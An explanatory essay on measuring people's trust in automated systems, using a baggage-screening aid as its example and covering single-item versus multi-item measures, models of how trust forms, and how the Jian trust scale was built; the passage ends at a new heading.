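# Measuring trust in automated systems with one question or many, and the limits of what people can report

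## What a trust score is meant to measure

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of a job for them, such as a pilot's attitude towards an autopilot, a driver's towards a car that steers itself, or a doctor's towards software that suggests a diagnosis. It matters because people tend to rely on machines they trust and reject machines they don't, and either can end badly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, trace serious research on trust in automation to the 1980s. They find that researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it.

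Suppose an airport has installed software that draws a red frame around anything in an X-ray image of a cabin bag that might be a weapon or a bomb. A screener then decides whether to pass the bag or send it for a search. After six months, the head of security wants to know whether the screeners trust this aid. She could ask each of them one question, "How much do you trust the baggage aid?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). She could give them a questionnaire of twelve statements, such as "The system is reliable", and average the ratings. Or she could use the machine's log to count how often they search flagged bags and how often they pass unflagged ones.

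One screener might answer 6 to the single question, average 4.5 on the twelve statements, and search only half of the bags that the aid flags. All three figures could be accurate. The single question leaves him to decide what trust means, and he may have been thinking of the gun the aid caught last week. To rate the twelve statements, he has to consider things he would not have brought up himself, such as whether the system could do harm, and his doubts lower the average. How many flagged bags he searches depends not only on trust but also on the length of the queue, how sure he is of his own eyes, and what his supervisor thinks of searches that turn up nothing. If the airport's rules required a search of every flagged bag, the log would show perfect agreement with the alarms whether or not he trusted the aid.

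### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the field starts from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), where trust is the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

Lee and See's definition of trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. If the screener could look inside every bag, he would know whether the aid was right and would not need to trust it. If a missed knife could do no harm, he would risk nothing by believing the aid, and it is hard to say what his trust would amount to. Kohn and colleagues likewise argue that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control replace trust. Experimenters therefore try to put something at stake. Some have offered bonuses to people working with the controls of a pasteurization plant,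 and others have threatened a simulated convoy with attack along a route that a planning aid helped to choose. The need for stakes also affects when the head of security should ask screeners about trust. A question asked after a sales demonstration measures their expectations of a product. The same question asked after a shift, when a wrong decision could have let a weapon onto a plane, comes much closer to measuring trust as Lee and See define it.

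Lee and See call trust an attitude. Earlier authors had used the word for an expectation, for a willingness to act and for the act itself. Lee and See separate these with a sequence they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The screener believes that the aid finds most bombs. He therefore feels that he can count on it, and this feeling is the attitude Lee and See call trust. So he intends to search whatever the aid flags, and he does unless the queue is too long.

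Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system act or following its advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. People may also rely on a system they distrust. An overworked screener may follow every alarm from a machine he doubts because he has no attention left to question them.

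The beliefs that come before trust are called perceived trustworthiness. They concern the qualities that would make the aid deserve trust, such as competence or honesty, though theories differ on which qualities count. Actual trustworthiness is a property of the aid itself, and depends on how many bombs it finds and how often it puts a frame around a harmless laptop charger. Users cannot see this directly. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on users' trust, describes how they judge it from cues instead, with an accuracy that depends on how good the cues are and how well they use them. At the airport, the cues would include the frames that turned out to be right, the supplier's brochure and what screeners tell each other.

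Questionnaires often conflate trust with perceived trustworthiness. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) includes a one-item measure of "general trust", but participants answer it by rating how trustworthy the advisor is from 1 to 100. The two usually go together, but a screener could rate the baggage aid as highly competent and still be unwilling to stake his job on it. A question about trustworthiness would miss that unwillingness.

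### Calibration, misuse and disuse

A high trust score is desirable only if the aid is trustworthy. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy the system is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. Parasuraman and Riley had already named the corresponding failures of behaviour in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when a screener barely glances at a bag because no red frame has appeared. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. For example, a screener who has searched fifty framed laptops and found nothing might let the fifty-first through even though it holds a bomb.

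Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, gave 64 professional screeners almost exactly this job in a simulation. The screeners worked with an aid that flagged 12 of the 16 images containing a bomb, along with 34 harmless ones. All the bombs were inside electronic devices. The screeners ignored 42% of the correct alarms when the devices were in separate trays and 54% when they were left in bags. They missed even more of the bombs that the aid failed to flag, 60% in trays and 82% in bags.

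The same screeners appear to have shown both disuse and misuse in the same session. No single trust score could describe that, because their trust would be both too high and too low. However, neither failure is certain. Huegli and colleagues attributed the missed bombs to over-reliance, but a screener who studied the image closely and failed to recognise the bomb would leave the same record. Some scepticism about the alarms was also reasonable, since only 12 of the 46 were correct. In an earlier experiment with 122 screeners, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found that how often people followed the alarms depended on the share that were correct. That share will be far smaller at a working airport, where hardly any bag contains a bomb.

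A 5 out of 7 does not convert into a percentage of bombs found, so it is not obvious what score a well-calibrated screener should give. The head of security can more easily check what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the supplier halves the false alarm rate and the scores do not change, either the screeners have not noticed or the measure is too coarse to show that they have. She should also say which function she is asking about. The aid in the 2022 experiment flagged only explosives, not guns or knives, and "How much do you trust it?" means something different for each type of threat. Lee and See call trust that distinguishes between a system's functions "functional specificity".

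### Inferring an attitude from answers

Trust is a latent variable, which means that researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from things they can observe, much as a teacher infers a pupil's grasp of algebra from test answers. In a questionnaire, researchers infer trust from ratings. Each question or statement that a respondent rates is an item, and a scale is a set of items whose ratings researchers combine into one or more scores. (People also use "scale" for the row of numbers a respondent chooses from, such as 1 to 7.) A single-item measure has only one item, usually a direct question about overall trust.

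The items in a scale may reflect one underlying quality or several, each called a dimension, or factor. Factor analysis is a statistical method used to find a small number of factors that could account for the correlations among the items. If ratings of the aid's skill correlate with one another across screeners, and so do ratings of its makers' honesty, but the two sets vary independently, the analysis will indicate two factors. The researcher must then work out what each one is.

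A measure is reliable to the extent that its scores are free of random error. Screeners misread a statement, tick the wrong box, or answer after a bad night. If a fifth of the variance in their scores comes from such accidents and the rest from lasting differences between them, the reliability is 0.8. Researchers have to estimate this figure, and their estimates depend on the method. Lee and See report two for Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, an older questionnaire about people's readiness to trust one another. Its internal consistency, which reflects how well the answers to its items agree, was 0.76. When people filled it in again seven months later, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.56. Some of that drop may be error that the first method does not detect, and some may be real changes in people's attitudes. Real change is a serious possibility for trust in a particular machine,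 since that trust ought to change as the user gains experience.

Validity is how well a score reflects what it is said to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. If the screeners rated all twelve statements according to how they felt about the airport's management, their answers would be consistent with one another and similar next month, but they would not measure their trust in the aid. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a primer for health and social researchers, recommends writing the items and checking that they cover the subject, then trying them out and discarding the weak ones, and finally testing the number of dimensions, the reliability and the validity. A researcher who writes a question on the morning of the study skips nearly all of these steps.

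One way to test validity is to check whether scores correlate with the behaviour they ought to predict, and the results so far for baggage aids are discouraging. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, gave an aid to 15 certified screeners and 15 students and measured their trust with the Jian scale, a twelve-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. On a scale from 1 to 7, screeners averaged 4.27 and students 3.95, a difference that was not statistically significant, yet screeners agreed with 76% of the alarms and students with 58%. Students with higher scores tended to agree with more alarms (a correlation of 0.56), but among screeners the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Huegli and colleagues used the same questionnaire with 59 of their screeners and found no significant correlation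 between scores and either following alarms (−0.11) or letting unflagged images pass (0.14).

The questionnaire may not be to blame for all of this. The screeners' correlation in the 2019 experiment rests on 12 people, so the true figure could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The analysis of behaviour left out three of the 15 screeners because they had kept the aid switched off throughout, and they may well have trusted it least. Agreeing with an alarm is also poor evidence of trust when people can see the gun for themselves, and certified screeners were much better at that than students. The larger experiment is harder to explain away, though 59 people are still too few to rule out a modest link between trust and letting unflagged images pass.

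### What researchers use in practice

Kohn and colleagues searched for studies published between 1970 and June 2020 and found thirty ways of measuring trust in automation, sixteen of them forms of self-report. The Jian scale was the most popular self-report measure with a citable source. But home-made measures were more common than any other kind, including measures of behaviour and of bodily signals such as eye movements. Most home-made measures were a single item, typically some version of "To what degree do you trust this system?" The review gives no percentage of its own for home-made measures, but cites a 2020 count in which 31% of the measures were home-made ratings, again mostly of one item. Home-made measures are still common, at least in neighbouring fields. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on people and robots, found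 custom questions in 26.5% of the studies and validated instruments in 20.6%.

Researchers' home-made trust questions often closely resemble published ones, so Kohn and colleagues suspect that many researchers write their own because they do not know what already exists. They also allow that the existing scales may not have met the researchers' needs. Either way, home-made questions give readers less reason to be confident in the findings and make studies harder to compare.

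That does not make the single question a bad measure. Kohn and colleagues reported that, as of 2021, nobody had thoroughly compared one-item and longer measures of trust in automation. So the head of security has to work out when several items measure trust better than one. More items should help if her trouble is random error, which tends to average out, or if trust has parts that one question misses. They are much less likely to help if a screener does not know how far he trusts the aid, or cannot tell that his trust has slipped since last month, because he would bring the same gap in his knowledge to all twelve statements. Before she decides how much weight to put on the scores, she also needs some idea of what no self-report can capture, however long the questionnaire.

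## Three models of how trust forms, and which part to measure

Two screeners, Ines and Tom, both answer 5 out of 7 when the head of security asks how much they trust the baggage aid. Ines joined two weeks ago. She likes machines in general and would probably have given a 5 to any aid the airport had bought. Tom has used this one for six months, on a lane where it has rarely flagged a harmless bag. If the airport switches to another supplier, Ines will probably give the new aid a 5 as well, while Tom will have to form a new judgment.

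The two fives look the same in a spreadsheet. To tell them apart, the head of security has to ask about the right stage of trust, and for that she needs some account of how trust forms. Much of the later work on trust questionnaires builds on three models, which differ over what is part of trust and what only leads to it.

### Trust as a willingness to take a risk

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wrote about people who work together, such as a manager and an employee. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not the person trusting can monitor or control them. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which comes slightly earlier in the sequence, since they count a willingness to act as an intention.

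This willingness depends on two things. The first is propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most before a person knows anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues mean a readiness to trust other people, and researchers on automation have adapted the idea to machines. The second is perceived trustworthiness, which Mayer and colleagues divide into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. In their example, a junior colleague would be unwise to confess a mistake to a mentor who is brilliant and scrupulous but has no attachment to them. A kind mentor who knows nobody in the company could do real damage to the junior's career.

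Ability applies easily to a baggage aid, but benevolence and integrity fit awkwardly. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to parties that seem to act with volition, and they say that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Software that frames suspicious shapes is arguably more like the weather than a mentor. Screeners may have opinions about whether the supplier exaggerated the detection rate, or whether management bought the aid to help them or to check up on them, but those are opinions about people. If a questionnaire asks whether "the system" has integrity, each screener has to decide whom the question is about.

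In this model, trust leads to action only when it exceeds the perceived risk. Perceived risk covers the stakes of the situation, not anything about the trusted party. Suppose Tom's trust stays level all year. On an ordinary morning he passes unframed bags after a quick look, but in a week when the police have warned of an attack, he studies every image. The log would show his reliance falling even though his trust had not changed. Mayer and colleagues do not say how to put trust and risk on a common scale, so nobody could calculate the point at which Tom changes his habits. But the head of security can at least record the threat level on the day she asks about trust.

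The outcome then changes Tom's beliefs about the aid. If he searches a framed bag and finds a knife, he thinks better of the aid's ability, and so he trusts it more. Other researchers had suggested that outcomes change trust directly. In Mayer and colleagues' model, outcomes change trust by changing beliefs about the other party, so after a run of good alarms, answers to a question about ability should change at least as soon as answers to a question about trust.

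They say a full test of the model needs separate measures of what causes trust, of trust itself and of the risks people go on to take. Risk-taking has to be measured as actual behaviour, and checking up on the other party counts against it. Trust is the hardest to measure, because a survey has to separate willingness from beliefs and actions. "The aid finds most weapons" is a statement about ability, while "On a busy shift I would pass an unframed bag after a quick look" comes closer to trust. The second statement also specifies what the aid is trusted to do, which addresses their objection that "Do you trust them?" leaves open "trust them to do what?"

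They also distinguish trust from predictability, which rules out the tempting item "the aid behaves predictably." A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. An aid that draws a frame around every laptop is just as predictable, and a screener could fully agree with the item while ignoring every frame.

The best evidence for the separation comes from workplaces and concerns trust in people. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) combined 132 independent samples. After correction for measurement error, trust correlated at 0.67 with perceived ability, 0.63 with benevolence, 0.62 with integrity and 0.27 with propensity. These causes overlap, but each still added something when the others were held constant, with coefficients of 0.39 for ability, 0.26 for benevolence, 0.15 for integrity and 0.12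 for propensity. Trust also correlated at 0.42 with risk-taking, such as delegating an important task or choosing not to monitor someone.

To get these figures, Colquitt and colleagues had to leave some well-known trust scales out of the trust analyses because those scales mixed questions about trust with questions about ability, benevolence and integrity. Such a scale cannot show whether ability leads to trust, since ability is already part of the score. They also compared scales that ask about willingness, scales that ask about expectations, and measures that ask people directly how much they trust someone. The kind of measure made little difference to most of the correlations. The direct questions correlated somewhat more strongly with benevolence, and somewhat less with integrity, than the others did. That is mildly encouraging for the head of security's single question, although trusting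 a supervisor is very different from trusting an X-ray aid.

### From information to reliance and back

Lee and See adapted the three factors to machines. Performance corresponds to ability, and covers what the automation does and how reliably. Process takes the place of integrity, and covers how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose takes the place of benevolence, and covers why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it for that. Lee and See acknowledge that a machine has no intentions, but it embodies those of its designers. A screener can therefore judge whether an aid designed to find explosives in electronics is useful on a lane full of ski boots, without imagining that the aid cares about him.

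Which of these a person draws on depends on the information available at the time. Muir had proposed that trust in a machine grows the way trust in a romantic partner is thought to, from predictability to dependability to faith. In an experiment with Moray, she found the reverse. The participants had read a description of what the automation was for, and they started from faith. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed order of stages. Ines has a briefing and a brochure to go on, so if she is asked about performance in her second week, her answers will mostly be guesses.

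People can tell the three bases of trust apart to some extent. Lee and Moray (1992) had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant and rate their trust on a separate scale for each basis. Lee and See report that changes in the system's performance explained more of the variation in the performance rating than in the other two, and that the presence of a fault affected the process rating most. If participants had only been reporting a general impression, the three ratings would have changed together.

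People form trust from information by three routes. On the analytic route, a person works out from the evidence how likely the machine is to be right, as Tom would if he kept a tally of alarms. Lee and See doubt that people do much of this, because even experts seldom make conscious calculations about matters they know well. On the analogical route, which takes less effort, a person puts the machine into a category, applies a rule, or goes by its reputation. In one experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings when there were false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. Ines, who has seen few alarms herself, may be relying on what she heard in the canteen.

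The affective route is a feeling that arises when events confirm or violate a person's expectations. Lee and See think this route has the greatest influence, and that feelings shape analysis more than the reverse. One reason they give is that nobody can model a complicated machine completely while doing a job, and emotion directs their limited attention to where something seems wrong. The other is that, in gambling studies, people with damage to a particular part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but kept making choices that cost them in the long run. Healthy people's skin conductance, a bodily sign of emotion, changed before risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky.

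That is good evidence that feeling guides some decisions, but the gambling task involved no automation. Extending the result to trust in a machine is an inference, which Lee and See make cautiously. They also cite a more closely related survey of more than 1,400 people, in which the credibility of a website depended heavily on things like speed of response, a street address and photographs of the organisation. None of these shows that the content is right. But people might reason that real firms have addresses, which would be the analogical route, so the survey does not settle how much of the effect is emotional. If Lee and See are right, a screener who felt sick after a near miss last month may mark down the aid's accuracy without having counted anything, and he might not be able to report that influence.

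A trust score should also reflect the relevant changes in the machine. People can show functional specificity, which means their trust distinguishes between parts of a system. In two of the plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in other controllers that worked independently. A question about "the system" would have obscured this difference. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. If it is low, trust reflects only long-run capability, and a screener's rating will take some time to reflect a software update.

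Lee and Moray found that a fairly simple equation could describe this lag. In its plainest form, trust moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the level that current performance supports:

new trust = old trust + k × (supported level − old trust)

Suppose an update should eventually raise a screener's trust from 4 to 6, and k is one half per shift, so that each shift closes half the remaining gap. His trust would be 5 after one shift, 5.5 after two and 5.75 after three. A survey on the first evening would measure half the effect. These values are invented, and k would vary across people and machines. In the pasteurization plant, the researchers' more elaborate time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how people relied on the automation.

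In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine lead to reliance on it, and relying on it produces new information that feeds back into those beliefs. Distrust can therefore persist, because someone who distrusts a machine tends not to use it and so learns little that could change their mind. The feedback can also magnify small differences. Two operators who start with almost the same level of trust may end up with very different levels if only one of them switches the automation on.

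How serious this trap is depends on what a person can observe without relying on the machine. An operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about the automatic controller. A baggage screener who ignores an aid still sees its frames on the screen, but a frame doesn't show whether the alarm was right. The screener usually finds that out only if someone searches the bag, so if he passes framed bags, he may never learn which ones held a bomb. The three screeners who kept the aid switched off throughout the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues did not see the frames at all. A low score from someone like that may be a first impression formed without any evidence, so the head of security should find out how many framed bags each screener has seen opened.

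The opposite error can sustain itself too. People monitor a machine less when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults they don't notice. Tom's good opinion of the aid comes from its lack of false alarms. Missed weapons mostly go undiscovered unless the airport tests for them, so six months of experience may have taught him almost nothing about how often the aid misses one.

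### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

A decade after Lee and See, *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) sorted the experimental findings by where differences in trust come from. The review covers 127 studies in 101 papers, found by searching for work from January 2002 to June 2013. A study qualified if people worked with an automated system towards a goal and the researchers related trust, or a behaviour connected with trust, to another variable. Because studies that measured only behaviour could qualify, some of the evidence is about reliance rather than trust itself.

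The model's three layers are dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust, which includes propensity to trust, is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the machine. Zhang et al., who used the model in research on self-driving vehicles, list culture, age, gender and personality as influences on dispositional trust.

Situational trust varies with external factors, such as the system's complexity, the difficulty of the task, the workload, and the risks and benefits the person sees in using the aid. It also varies with internal factors, such as the person's mood, expertise, attention and self-confidence. If Tom answers at the end of a double shift, he may give a 5 partly because he no longer trusts his own eyes.

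Learned trust comes from what a person knows or has experienced, and Hoff and Bashir divide it into two kinds. Initial learned trust forms before the person uses the system, and is based on the system's reputation, experience with similar technology and whatever the person understands of how the system works. Dynamic learned trust develops during use, as the system succeeds and fails. It depends on the timing and type of errors as well as their number, and design features such as appearance and feedback affect how people interpret what they see.

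The three layers all influence one person's trust at the same moment. Ines's 5 might come mostly from disposition and Tom's mostly from learning, but the model has no weights for dividing a score among the layers. A researcher can estimate the layers only by measuring at different times or asking different questions.

Merritt and Ilgen showed why the timing matters in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), with a task very like Ines's and Tom's. In their study, 255 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid, and answered the same six trust items before and after using it. Propensity to trust machines predicted the early answers but not the later ones. Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the items had measured a disposition at the start and a judgement based on history at the end. The students also perceived the same machine differently, and their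 perceptions explained 52% of the variance in trust over and above the aid's actual characteristics.

So a trust score from the first morning may reflect the screener more than the aid. It is less clear that propensity always stops mattering later. In *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task*, people rated their trust before and after searching for targets with and without automated help. Scores fell over the session. People with a higher propensity to trust machines gave higher scores on average, and propensity was no more closely tied to the first rating than to the last. Colquitt and colleagues also found that, among coworkers, propensity still had a small effect on trust after accounting for ability, benevolence and integrity. One possible explanation is that propensity loses influence only as fast as people get evidence about what they are trusting.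 A screener who rarely hears what a search turned up gets much less evidence in an hour than a student who learns the truth about every bag.

Propensity may also affect how people learn. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) describes an experiment in which 225 participants searched 200 luggage images with an aid whose reliability changed. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more when the aid's reliability rose or fell. This goes against the idea that people who like machines are gullible about them, as does an older result that Lee and See cite. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Ines might therefore lose faith in a bad aid faster than a colleague who expected little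 of it.

A single survey also can't show whether someone's trust is rising or falling. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that two people can have the same level of trust at one moment while their trust is changing in different ways. Failures also tend to lower trust more than successes raise it. Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 participants do a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector, and grouped them by how their trust changed over time. They found three patterns, which were associated with differences in personal characteristics they had surveyed beforehand. The average across a workforce could stay flat while some people's trust rose and other people's fell sharply.

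### Questions that tell two equal scores apart

The most obvious way to separate Ines from Tom is to ask about machines in general. Ines should agree more strongly with a statement such as "I usually give a new machine the benefit of the doubt". The best time to ask would have been before either of them used the aid, because six months with a good one might have made Tom more trusting of machines generally. The head of security would not have to write the questions herself, because *Qualitative Meta-analysis of Propensity to trust measurement* found 26 measures of propensity, used in 179 studies between 1966 and 2018. She should check that the questions in the one she picks are about machines. Those in Rotter's scale, for instance, are about parents and strangers.

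A question about the aid's record should work the other way, since Tom has seen the record and Ines hasn't. But "The aid gives few false alarms" is a poor choice, because Ines may agree only because she thinks well of machines. Merritt and Ilgen's results suggest that personal differences affect what people perceive. It would be better to ask for a number: "Of the last 20 bags it framed on your lane, how many turned out to be harmless?" The head of security can compare the answer with search records. She should also offer "I don't know" as a choice, which may be Ines's most informative answer.

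She could also ask how much each of them would trust a machine that neither has used, such as a new body scanner. A high rating from Ines and a middling one from Tom would be consistent with the idea that her trust is general and his is specific to this aid. It would not prove this, because Tom might know something about body scanners.

For the strongest test, which takes longer, she can repeat the original question after the aid has performed noticeably worse for a while and see whose answers have changed. Tom may not be the only one to respond. The 2014 luggage experiment suggests that people with high expectations can react sharply to a decline if they notice it. She would need the log to know whether Ines had encountered any of the new false alarms.

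The same reasoning shows when to ask about each part of trust and what kind of question to use. The wordings below are examples for the baggage aid, and nobody has validated them.

| What to measure | When to measure it | Kind of question or record |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | Before the person has heard about the aid | A statement about machines in general: "I usually give a new machine the benefit of the doubt" |
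| Initial learned trust | After the briefing, before the first shift | "From what you have heard, how far could you count on this aid to find explosives?" |
| Perceived performance | After the person has seen both correct and false alarms | An estimate to check against records: "Of the last 20 framed bags, how many were harmless?" |
| Perceived process | After training, and again after a puzzling failure | "I can usually see why it framed a bag" |
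| Perceived purpose | After the briefing, and whenever the airport changes how it uses the aid | "We use this aid for the job it was designed to do" |
| Trust itself | During a shift or straight after it | Willingness to take a named risk: "On a busy shift I would pass an unframed bag after a quick look" |
| Situational influences | At the same moment as the trust question | Workload, the stakes that day, confidence in one's own eyes |
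| Dynamic learned trust | Several times, including after known successes and failures | The same trust question, with the date and the aid's recent record |
| Reliance | Throughout | The log of framed bags searched and unframed bags passed |

Asking screeners all of these questions every week would be impractical. If the head of security wants to know whether the briefing worked, she needs to measure initial learned trust and perhaps perceived purpose. If she wants to know whether screeners have come to trust the system after an update, she needs repeated trust ratings and estimates of performance. She can skip propensity unless she is comparing groups with different staff.

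### Causes of trust and dimensions of trust

Trust can depend on every factor in the table and still be one quantity, so a good questionnaire doesn't have to cover them all and add them up. Lee and See call trust "a multi-dimensional construct" because it rests on several characteristics of the trusted party, but having several causes does not give trust several dimensions. Body temperature can rise because of an infection, heatstroke or a reaction to a drug, and a thermometer still needs only one scale.

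In the model of Mayer and colleagues, ability, benevolence and integrity are causes of trust, but "are not trust per se". They contribute to a single willingness to be vulnerable, which is trust itself and varies from low to high. On this view, a questionnaire with separate sections on ability, benevolence and integrity measures three dimensions of perceived trustworthiness, and may not measure trust at all. If a factor analysis finds three factors in the answers, that confirms that people distinguish the three beliefs, but it cannot show that trust has three parts, because none of the questions was about trust.

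Averaging the belief ratings with the willingness rating can also produce a misleading score. Suppose a screener rates the aid 7 for performance and 7 for purpose, but rates his willingness to pass an unframed bag only 1 because he once saw a colleague lose her job over a missed knife. His average is 5, the same as that of another screener who answers 5 to all three questions. The average hides their difference in willingness, so it doesn't show that the first screener will hardly rely on the aid while the second often will.

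However, participants in the pasteurization plant experiment rated their trust in performance, process and purpose separately, and those ratings changed in response to different events. If people can feel sure of what a machine does but uneasy about why someone installed it, perhaps these are two attitudes rather than two reasons for one. Lee and See can accommodate this more easily than Mayer and colleagues, because they define trust as an attitude towards the machine and treat the decision to rely on it as a later step. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because asking about each basis separately was almost certain to produce separate answers. The differences between those answers may show only that people can report on the evidence they are using.

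Differences within willingness itself would make a more convincing case for dimensions. A screener might readily search whatever the aid frames but be unwilling to pass what it leaves unframed, or he might rely on it for explosives but not for knives. A single number could not represent these differences in what he trusts the aid to do, even if the researcher knew what caused them. The question "trust them to do what?" and the idea of functional specificity both suggest dimensions of this kind, which would cut across the usual division into ability, benevolence and integrity.

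A head of airport security may find the distinction academic, because she has to act on the result. If screeners average 3 out of 7, the right response depends on the cause. If the aid raises too many false alarms, she needs to take that up with the supplier. If screeners cannot see why the aid frames what it does, they need training. If they suspect that management is using it to monitor them, a better detection rate will not help. A pure measure of trust would show that she has a problem without identifying the cause.

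This is a good reason for her to ask about causes, and there are two more. First, beliefs about trustworthiness sometimes predict what people do even when their level of trust is already known. In the analysis by Colquitt and colleagues, ability and integrity each made a small contribution to predicting risk-taking (0.12 and 0.15) in addition to that of trust (0.25). Second, the causes may indicate how long trust will last. Lee and See cite research in which trust with a single basis was more fragile than trust with several. Tom trusts the aid because it has seldom given him a false alarm, so a month with many false alarms could end his trust.

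None of these reasons requires her to include the causes in the trust score. She can ask one or more questions about willingness to rely on the aid, report the answer as trust, and report performance, process and purpose alongside it. If trust and perceived performance both fall in the spring while the other two hold steady, she knows to look first at performance. A single average of all these scores would show a smaller drop and wouldn't show where it came from.

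## How the main trust questionnaires were built

The head of security would rather use a published questionnaire than write her own. Several exist, and each is a page of short statements with a row of numbers beside every statement. The meaning of a score depends on where the statements came from, and developers have found them in two ways.

Some developers of trust questionnaires collect words that people connect with trust, ask other people how the words relate to one another, and turn each group of similar words into a statement. Others start from a theory. A developer who accepted the model of Mayer and colleagues, for instance, would write separate statements about ability, benevolence and integrity, and then check whether people's answers fall into those groups.

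A scale built from everyday words associated with trust can reveal parts of trust that no theorist had thought of, but some of those words may have little to do with machines. A scale built on a theory has a reason for every item, but it inherits any mistakes in the theory.

### From 138 words to twelve statements

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the Jian scale, which Chavaillaz and colleagues gave to baggage screeners, was developed from words. Most researchers cite the journal article that followed in 2000. Earlier trust questionnaires had taken their items from whichever theory the researcher preferred, but Jian and colleagues wanted evidence from ordinary English speakers. They modelled their method on a study of sitting comfort. They also wanted to know whether trusting a machine differs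 from trusting a person, so they ran each step for three kinds of trust: between people, between people and automated systems, and in general.

Jian and colleagues began with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauruses. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related to trust, negatively related or unrelated, or said they did not know. The students also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied some new words. The researchers dropped a word if at least four of the seven students called it unrelated under all three headings. They also dropped words that some students thought positive and others negative, such as "assertion". This left 96 words.

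They made an exception for words from earlier trust questionnaires, which they kept whatever the students thought of them. "Familiarity" survived in this way.

Next, 120 people from the university rated how each of the 96 words was related to trust or distrust, on a seven-point scale. Each person worked under one heading and rated the words for either trust or distrust. The two sets of ratings were nearly opposite, so Jian and colleagues decided that one scale could cover both. For each heading, they then took the ten words most positively related to trust and the ten most negatively related. Because the lists overlapped, they contained only 30 different words, half of them favourable. "Familiarity" was now among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems, along with "loyalty" and "honor".

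Another 30 people, ten under each heading, rated how similar the words in every pair were, from 1 (totally different) to 7 (almost the same). Those rating the words with automated systems in mind had to compare pairs such as "love" and "sneaky". Thirty words make 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), and rating them all took each person between one and two hours.

Jian and colleagues grouped the words with cluster analysis, which starts with each word on its own and joins the two most similar. It then treats the pair as a unit, whose similarity to any other word is the average of the two words' ratings. As an invented example, suppose "cruel" and "harm" join first, and people had rated "sneaky" 4 for similarity to "cruel" and 2 for similarity to "harm". The pair's similarity to "sneaky" is then 3. The joining continues until all the words belong to a single tree.

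The number of clusters depends on where the researcher cuts the tree. A factor analysis of the earlier ratings had given between 11 and 13 groups of words, so Jian and colleagues looked for a cut that would give a similar number. They got 12 clusters for trust in automated systems and wrote a statement for each.

| Statement | Words in the cluster |
|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat |
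| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | sneaky, steal |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | mistrust, suspicion, distrust |
| 4. I am wary of the system | beware |
| 5. The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | cruel, harm |
| 6. I am confident in the system | assurance, confidence |
| 7. The system provides security | security |
| 8. The system has integrity | honor, integrity |
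| 9. The system is dependable | fidelity, loyalty |
| 10. The system is reliable | honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love |
| 11. I can trust the system | entrust |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | familiarity |

People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

The tenth statement shows how much Jian and colleagues had to decide for themselves. Its cluster of six words includes honesty, friendship and love as well as reliability. A question about love would make no sense for a baggage-screening aid, and they wrote "The system is reliable". Someone else might have written "The system is honest" from the same six words and would have got different answers.

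The first statement is based on seven words and the last on only one, but a plain average counts them equally. Suppose Ines and Tom give the same ratings on every statement except the one about familiarity. Tom, who has used the aid for six months, gives it a 7, and Ines gives it a 1. His average will be half a point higher than hers, though nothing else in their answers suggests he trusts the aid more.

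### What Jian and colleagues did not test

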